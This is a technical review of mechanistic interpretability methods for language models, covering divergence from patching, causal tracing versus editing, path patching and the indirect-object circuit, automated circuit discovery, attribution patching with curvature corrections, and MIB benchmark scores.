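A patched run combines parts of two runs, and the combination may not occur on any real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose two numbers in a model's state always lie within a circle of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper proves that with enough patches of this kind, some will produce states outside the region that natural states occupy, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

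They also measured the divergence in three common kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with its reconstruction from a dictionary of features, and exchanging learned directions within a vector. In all three, the altered states were further from the natural states than the natural states were from each other.

Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix that maps the unnatural part to zero, the layer's output doesn't change. Later layers may also use only the sign of a number, so replacing 5 with 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs alongside the rest of the state.

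Divergence is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is inactive in normal use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units whose outputs sum to a score. A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, and the patch adds the average difference between the classes to a B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
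| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches flip the answer to A. In case 1, however, the entire score comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state, so the patch produces the right answer by a route the network never uses on its own.

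Such a route can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With a weak signal, the patched state still gave A. With a stronger signal, it gave C, even though a signal of that strength would not normally produce C. A researcher who tested only weak signals would consider the patch safe, and no experiment can cover every context.

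One remedy is to move each patched state to the nearest mixture of natural states, though such a mixture is not necessarily natural itself. In the example, this moves both patched states to the midpoint between the two natural A states and removes both flips. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the flips. Their own numbers seem to support a weaker conclusion, because the network gives the midpoint a score of 0, so it isn't a recognizable A either. The correction also removes the flip in case 2, even though that flip went through unit 1, which is active for natural A states.

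Grant and colleagues' main proposal applies to methods that learn which directions in a vector to exchange. It adds a training penalty for the distance between the patched vector and the average of natural vectors that should have the same meaning. On artificial data, training with this penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still produced the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues say the penalty lowers the risk of hidden routes but does not rule them out. The penalty also applies to harmless divergence.

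Nadaf added a divergence check to a software library for reward models. It measures how far a patched state lies from the usual range, then labels distant states harmless if they have little effect on the output and harmful if they have a large one. The check is useful as a warning, but the size of an effect is weak evidence about its cause. A patch with little effect in one context may have a large one in another, as with class C, and a distant state may have a large effect through the model's normal pathway. Grant and colleagues argue that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make, and they offer no general test. They recommend reporting the divergence and repeating the patch in different contexts.

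### Restoring an answer, changing it and producing it

Meng and colleagues chose which MLP layer to edit by assuming that the best place to change a fact is the layer where causal tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. Then they edited that layer to insert a false answer and measured how well the edit worked.

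At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Edits worked even for many facts whose strongest tracing effects were in layers that the editing methods don't change.

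This editing method's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more in these experiments, and the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. The tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They helped most when the task closely resembled causal tracing, with noise added to the subject and the model trained to give the right answer anyway.

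Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a fact is present while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows where a change to the weights can override it. They therefore don't conclude that the tracing results are wrong. Many layers may be able to supply the fact, although only some of them normally do.

Copying an activation can also mislead because a middle-layer head may collect signals from earlier layers and pass them on. Copying that head's output then restores the behaviour even though other components did the computation. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these roles by copying weights instead of activations. It gives the same input to a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. It then replaces the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with those from the trained version and tests whether the base model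 moves towards the trained one.

They measure this movement inside the model, because instruction following affects a whole response and not one token. First they average the difference between the trained model's internal states with and without an instruction, which gives a direction $v$. The number $F$ is the similarity between a model's state and $v$. The score for component $c$ is the average over many inputs of

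$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

This uses the same recovery formula but changes weights instead of activations. For comparison, they also copy the component's activation from the trained model into the base model on the same input. Suppose a middle-layer head has identical weights in both models but receives different inputs from earlier layers. Copying its activation may restore the behaviour, but copying its weights changes nothing. A high activation score with a low weight score therefore suggests that the component is relaying a difference that arises in earlier layers.

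Sun and colleagues use both tests to describe a sequence in which components in early layers produce the signal to follow an instruction, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response. Calling the early components sources means only that further training changed them in a way that matters. An ability the base model already had might not show up, because the weights behind it could be the same in both models. For attention heads, the researchers copy only the query and output weights, since several heads can share the same key and value weights, so changes to the key and value weights go untested.

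Sun and colleagues also used the scores to decide how to combine specialized models, and the combined models had the best average performance of those compared. This shows that the scores are useful, but given the results of Hase and colleagues, a successful change to a model's weights is weak evidence of where an ability originates.

### When both directions agree

Intervening on a single component gives much better evidence when that component passes both the denoising and noising tests. An input to an AND gate fails the denoising test, and an input to an OR gate fails the noising test. The neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit passes both. Restoring it brings back "Prize", so no parallel component needs to be restored too. Corrupting it removes "Prize", so no backup fully replaces it. On the prompts tested, the information that distinguishes the clean input from the corrupted one reaches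 the output through that neuron.

When noising and denoising both point to the same component, self-repair mostly strengthens the result, because it makes noising effects smaller and a large effect appeared despite it. The exception is a patch that disrupts later components, which can make the damage look larger than the component's own contribution. Agreement between the two directions also makes unnatural states a less likely explanation, because a hidden route would have to produce the same effects as the normal one in two different settings.

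A component that only relays information from earlier components would also pass both tests, so agreement in both directions doesn't show that the component performs the computation. If it is a relay, the researcher can look for the source of the information by patching the connections leading into it, instead of searching the whole model again.

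## Searching for whole circuits

Once patching has identified an important component, researchers want to know which earlier components supply its input and which later ones use its output. To find out, they treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output. The input to a head in layer 9 is a sum that includes the output of every earlier component, and an experimenter can replace one term of that sum for that head alone. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers propose as the part of the model that performs a task.

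### Patching one connection

Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from a head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes it only for chosen receivers. Suppose we want to know whether head A directly affects the queries of head B:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give A its output from the new sentence, hold every other head at its original output, and save the queries that B would compute.
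3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only B's queries with the saved ones. Let everything after B respond as usual and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from A to B through a third head. The MLP layers still respond, so a "direct" effect can pass through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

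### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards. They patched the path from each head at the last word to the logits, then the paths into the heads this revealed, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the classes work as follows:

| Class | Heads | Where the search found them | What they do |
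|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | paths to the logits | attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | paths to the logits | attend to names and lower their scores |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | paths to the name movers' queries | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | paths to the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | attend from the second "John" to the first |
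| Induction heads | 4 | paths to the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous token heads | 2 | paths to the induction heads' keys | copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Backup name movers | 8 | paths to the logits, with the name movers removed | copy the name when the name movers cannot |

(The S stands for "subject", here John.)

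Path patching shows that a head matters to its receiver, but working out what the head does takes other experiments. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the residual-stream vector at a name, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. This shows that name movers copy whatever name they attend to. The evidence for some other classes is weaker. Three of the duplicate token and induction heads have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues didn't check the weights of either class in detail.

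"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. This measure, called faithfulness, can't reveal that a circuit is missing a backup, because if the model uses two parallel circuits and either can do the task, each is faithful on its own.

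Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the sets that made the two differ most found some that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

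A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads shows why both tests are needed. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

The last test, minimality, checks that no head is unnecessary. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value. This threshold is low, and many of the backup heads only just exceeded it.

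Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

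The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the MLP layers kept running throughout. GPT-2 small could still do the task with any one MLP layer except the first removed, but not with all the later ones removed together.

### Pruning edge by edge

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues noticed that researchers tend to find circuits by following the same routine: they choose a task and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and patch connections until only the needed ones remain. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching.

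ACDC needs a graph of the model, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold $\tau$. It starts with the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current graph and $H_{\text{new}}$ the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

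$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. The edges that survive form the circuit.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search takes one forward pass per candidate edge. One run on the indirect-object task took eight minutes on an A100 graphics processor, with each head's queries, keys and values grouped. Runs on larger graphs sometimes took several hours when they kept more than a tenth of the edges.

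ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, ACDC returned nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Together, these heads can do the task.

The nine did not include the negative name movers. A search that maximizes the logit difference tends to discard these heads because removing them raises the score. ACDC found them using KL divergence, but only after Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about a fourteenth of its earlier value. It then kept 443 edges, including some from heads that are not in the published circuit. A researcher can't simply count these edges as errors, because the published circuit failed the hardest completeness test and may have wrongly left some of them out.

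The result also depends on the metric and the corrupted prompts. In one experiment, it also depended on the order in which ACDC examined the edges. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on small transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known. Clean and corrupted prompts normally have the same word positions, so the search missed every component that depended only on position. Randomizing the position information in the corrupted prompts solved this.

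### Estimating every edge from gradients

Attribution patching avoids running the model once per edge. A gradient measures how fast the metric changes when an internal number changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for every component. Multiplying a component's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted states gives an estimate of the patching effect. In edge attribution patching, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

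$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean input $s$ and the corrupted input $s'$, $L$ is the metric, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ in the clean run. If the output of $u$ is a single number that falls from 3 to 1, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$.

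*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scores every edge using only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did.

The scores were less accurate than this success suggests. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Inaccurate scores can still be useful if they mostly rank important edges above unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

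The estimate fails badly where the metric is flat. Suppose the logit difference equals a head's output up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger output. The head outputs 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted output lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the head gets a score of zero. If the metric is KL divergence from the clean run, every edge gets a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and all its gradients are zero there.

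*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this with integrated gradients. Instead of using only the clean input, this method averages the gradient over $m$ inputs that blend the clean and corrupted ones:

$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the blending happens in the vectors that represent the input words, before the first layer. In the flat example, suppose the head's output rises evenly as the input changes from corrupted to clean. With ten blends, the output takes the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the first three values and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.3 and the score is $-3 \times 0.3 = -0.9$, close to the true effect of −1.

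This again gives a score for every edge. The computation required grows with the number of blends but not with the number of edges. One drawback is that each blend changes the whole input, so the gradients come from runs in which every component has shifted, whereas a real patch changes only one connection.

### Learning which parts to keep

A mask turns the search into a training problem. Each component gets an adjustable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a mixture of the component's two states:

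$$m_i \cdot \text{clean state} + (1 - m_i) \cdot \text{corrupted state}$$

Training adjusts only the mask, not the model's weights. It keeps the output close to the full model's while a penalty pushes as many of the mask's numbers as possible towards 0. At the end, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1 and keeps the components with a 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method, Subnetwork Probing, in this way. Seth and colleagues' software includes another version, IBCircuit, which needs no corrupted prompts and trains for 1,000 rounds by default.

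Because the mask covers all the components at once, training can find components that work only in combination. But it can also find meaningless combinations. When Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small model, mask learning could still bring the model's output somewhat closer to the target by choosing which components to keep, especially when it replaced the others with zeros. They took this as a sign that mask learning is more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

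### When the linear estimate fails

A gradient predicts the effect of a patch exactly only if the metric changes along a straight line between the two states. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied what happens when it doesn't. If a patch changes a component's state from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the true effect on the metric $M$ is

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\text{gradient estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta}_{\text{curvature}} + \text{remainder}$$

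where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. For example, if the metric is $a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient estimate is 4, and the curvature term supplies the missing 4.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patched component. Earlier repairs corrected for curvature in the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature produced errors of more than 750 percent, which was worse than making no correction.

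The reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate, so a higher score means a less reliable estimate. In the $a^2$ example the score is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the curvature term takes one extra backward pass per component and doesn't require the full matrix $H$. A researcher can then score all components with gradients and correct only those with high reliability scores.

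One correction would not help in the flat example, because the second derivative there is also zero. Dividing the patch into several small steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each step fixes this. According to Zhang and Wang's error bound, doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining error to a quarter.

The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

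| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On facts, even five steps barely reduced the error. In Gemma-2-2B, the factual error stayed at about 41 percent both with this method and with integrated gradients applied to one head at a time. Both methods should converge on the true effect with enough steps, so either the change is too abrupt for five or ten steps to approximate, or something other than curvature adds to the error.

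The correction can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, one of Wang and colleagues' previous token heads, ranks 7th by true patching effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would miss it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

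The flags also produce false alarms. In Pythia-410M, the cutoff flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. False alarms only add computing time. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged components (with a stricter cutoff of 0.1) gave 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation.

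### Choosing parts together

Even exact patching effects can rank components wrongly when measured one at a time. If the name movers in GPT-2 small are disabled, their backups take over, so the name movers seem unimportant. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured a noising score of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers, although the model relies on the name movers in a normal run.

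Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed intact without her throw. The equivalent in a transformer is to patch one group of components while pinning later components to their states from the run before the patch. The pinned components, called witnesses, can't compensate for the patch. With this change, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

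Patching components in groups can also reveal the interaction, because a backup can't take over for a head when both are patched. The difficulty is the number of groups, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form more than 700 trillion different sets of ten.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads are worth testing. Every head starts with the same adjustable score. At each step, the algorithm adds random noise to the scores, patches the $k$ highest-scoring heads together and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. It may also pin some later heads. It then adjusts the scores so that heads from damaging sets are chosen more often. The sets start large, to catch effects that need several heads, and shrink during training, to separate the useful heads from the rest. The algorithm then ranks all the heads using the adjustments made during training.

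The compute JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, not on the number of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. In the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than patching heads separately.

JuntaLearner scored about as well on average as exact patching of single heads when it used one fixed configuration per model, and modestly better when it was tuned for each task. Starting with large sets improved the results in all three models. Pinning every eligible later head lowered all the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse in other respects. The experiments support patching in sets more than they support pinning, although the name-mover example makes pinning look like the main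 advance.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) also select heads and neurons jointly in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. Their algorithm uses soft interventions, which can alter a component partially instead of completely. Like a mask, these interventions turn a search through separate sets into a continuous optimization problem. Constraints lead to a yes-or-no decision for each component. Researchers can run the search with different measures of behaviour, such as accuracy or fairness.

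### Circuits made of single neurons

The smallest components in most of these searches are heads and whole MLP layers. Many researchers expected circuits of individual neurons to be too large to be useful, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that represent a layer's state with a small number of active features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of these features.

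Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. They used the activations of the MLP neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which runs the model normally but treats attention weights and other nonlinear parts as constants when computing gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

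The test task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 such pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others, replacing all the neurons outside the circuit with their averages. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two word positions as two, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

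The connections were less sparse. Recovering more than 80 percent of the behaviour took roughly 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, so a circuit with relatively few neurons can still have too many connections to read as a diagram.

A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons for this one. The researchers picked out 23 of them, using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the top answer in the expected way, though the researchers chose how strongly to change each group. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from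 the capital to the state.

### What an edge does not say

ACDC and mask learning return a selected set of parts. Attribution patching and JuntaLearner rank the parts, and the researcher decides where to cut off the ranking. In either case, an edge from one head to another means that replacing what passes between them changes the output, but it doesn't identify what information passes.

The edges from the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads, for example, might carry the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the fourth word"), and the circuit diagram would look the same. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from two kinds of altered sentence. They compared the results with the drop in logit difference from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the position produced at least 88 percent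 of that drop, while changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8 percent. So the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on a position, which the original search could not have shown.

A single node can also do two jobs. In the model that completes Python documentation, one attention head does different things at different word positions. Researchers could distinguish these jobs by patching each position separately, but ACDC could not because it treated the head as one node at all positions.

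## Benchmark scores for circuits

Search methods often return different circuits for the same task, and for years each paper tested its own method on its own prompts. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that supplied the altered sentences about Mary and John, gave researchers a common test in 2025. Its circuit localization track turns a ranking of a model's components into a score for each model and task. (A second track tests methods for finding a named variable inside a vector.)

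### Tasks, models and test sets

MIB uses four kinds of task and four models. It pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75 percent of the answers right. This leaves twelve pairs, counting addition and subtraction as separate tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John" | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) |
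| Arithmetic | add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama-3.1 |
| Simple multiple choice | pick the colour of a box from four options, after the prompt has named the colour | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC | answer multiple-choice science questions from school | Gemma-2 (easy questions only), Llama-3.1 (easy and hard) |

Every input comes with a fixed counterfactual input, so no method can improve its score by choosing a more convenient one. Researchers develop their methods on public examples, but the leaderboard scores come from private test sets. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the private set for indirect objects has 1,000 sentences, with names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test sets, and the one for simple multiple choice has only 50 questions.

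For each combination, entrants can upload nine circuits that keep between 0.1 and 50 percent of the model. They can instead upload a score for every component, and the benchmark builds the nine circuits from the highest-scoring components. A circuit that keeps a whole attention head counts as keeping all the edges that leave it, so circuits made of nodes can be compared with circuits made of edges at the same size.

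### From a circuit to a score

To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark runs the model on the original input and replaces everything outside the circuit with its state on the counterfactual input. Faithfulness is then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the original input's right answer and the counterfactual's, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with everything replaced. This is the recovery formula from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit.

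Faithfulness can rise above 1 because some components lower the score of the right answer. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, lower the score of the name they attend to. A circuit without them uses their states from the counterfactual sentence, where the answer is "John". They then stop lowering the score of "Mary", the right answer, and may lower the score of "John" instead, so "Mary" outscores "John" by more in the circuit than in the full model.

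A circuit's faithfulness usually depends on its size, so MIB measures it at every size and summarizes the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues write the two as

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

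where $k$ is the share of the model that the circuit keeps. In practice the benchmark averages the values at neighbouring sizes, multiplies by the distance between the sizes, and adds up the results. Here are three invented methods, measured at sizes 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Method | Faithfulness at 0 | at 0.5 | at 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: matches the model with half of it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
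| B: overshoots with half of it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| C: needs the whole model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For method A, the CPR is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Its distances from 1 are 1, 0 and 0, so its CMD is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. Method B has the best CPR, but its CMD is no better than that of method C, which found nothing. Random rankings perform much like C, with a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on the private test sets.

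Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR when the goal is to find components that help the model do a task, and CMD when the goal is to explain everything the model does on the task, including what lowers its performance. Most work on localization has the second goal.

For a single series of circuits, CMD is at least the gap between CPR and 1. A method with a CPR of 3, for example, has an average faithfulness of 3, so its average distance from 1 is at least 2. A CPR above 1 is therefore enough to show that a series of circuits overshoots.

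### When exact patching loses to an estimate

Estimating each edge's effect can rank edges better than measuring it exactly by patching. On the indirect object task, Mueller and colleagues found that patching had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Integrated gradients, which estimate the effects, scored 0.03 and 0.02 in the same models.

Exact patching also did badly on a model whose circuit is known. The model comes from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to do their tasks through a chosen circuit, with the other components meant to contribute nothing. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a ranking places a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Exact patching scored 0.28, a random ranking 0.44, and the gradient methods between 0.71 and 0.81. Random rankings score 0.5 on average,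 so the 0.44 is chance variation, but exact patching usually ranked edges outside the circuit above edges in it.

The likely reason is that the ranking and the test measure different things. Exact patching changes one edge while the rest of the model works normally, whereas the benchmark keeps a few edges and replaces everything else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the effects of individual edges need not add up to the effect of a circuit. For example, an edge and its backup both rank low, so a small circuit may leave out both. Integrated gradients use inputs between the original and the counterfactual, so they measure each edge while the rest of the model has partly changed. This makes them a poorer estimate of the effect of a single patch but perhaps a better guide to which edges a circuit needs.

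Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, found something similar when they patched whole heads and MLP layers one at a time. Rankings from denoising differed from random rankings by only about 0.01 in average CPR. Restoring one component in a fully corrupted run usually has little effect, because the other inputs to later components are still corrupted. Noising scored 0.86 higher on average, but it was unreliable. On the public validation examples for indirect objects, it scored 1.55 in GPT-2 small and only 0.42 in Llama-3.1, where a random ranking would score about 0.25.

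### The 2025 shared task

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for a competition. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. One version averaged the edge scores of three gradient methods, and another used gradient scores as the starting point for training a mask. A hybrid version averaged the mask's scores with those of the three gradient methods.

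A second team, Nikankin and colleagues, noticed that some edges help on some examples and hurt on others. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped the edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table compares two of the entries with integrated gradients, a strong earlier method, on the private test sets.

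| Model and task | CPR: integrated gradients | CPR: hybrid | CPR: sign filter | CMD: integrated gradients | CMD: hybrid | CMD: sign filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 1.85 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1, indirect objects | 2.08 | – | 2.39 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
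| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | 1.05 | – | 1.22 | 0.14 | – | 0.45 |

The hybrid raised CPR in all three combinations it was tested on, but these covered only the two smallest models. The sign filter improved CMD only slightly because there was little room for improvement. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, it raised CPR but made CMD three times worse. The path method matched the best CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small (0.02), but its CMD on the same task in Qwen-2.5 was much worse, at 0.57.

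The CPR and CMD scores in the table can't come from the same circuits. A series with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43, yet the hybrid's CMD is 0.03. A method can do well on both metrics by building two series. For CPR, for instance, it can rank edges by how much they help, and for CMD by the size of their effect in either direction. So a method that ranks near the top on both metrics has not necessarily found a single series of circuits that does well on both.

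### Overshoot at the top of the leaderboard

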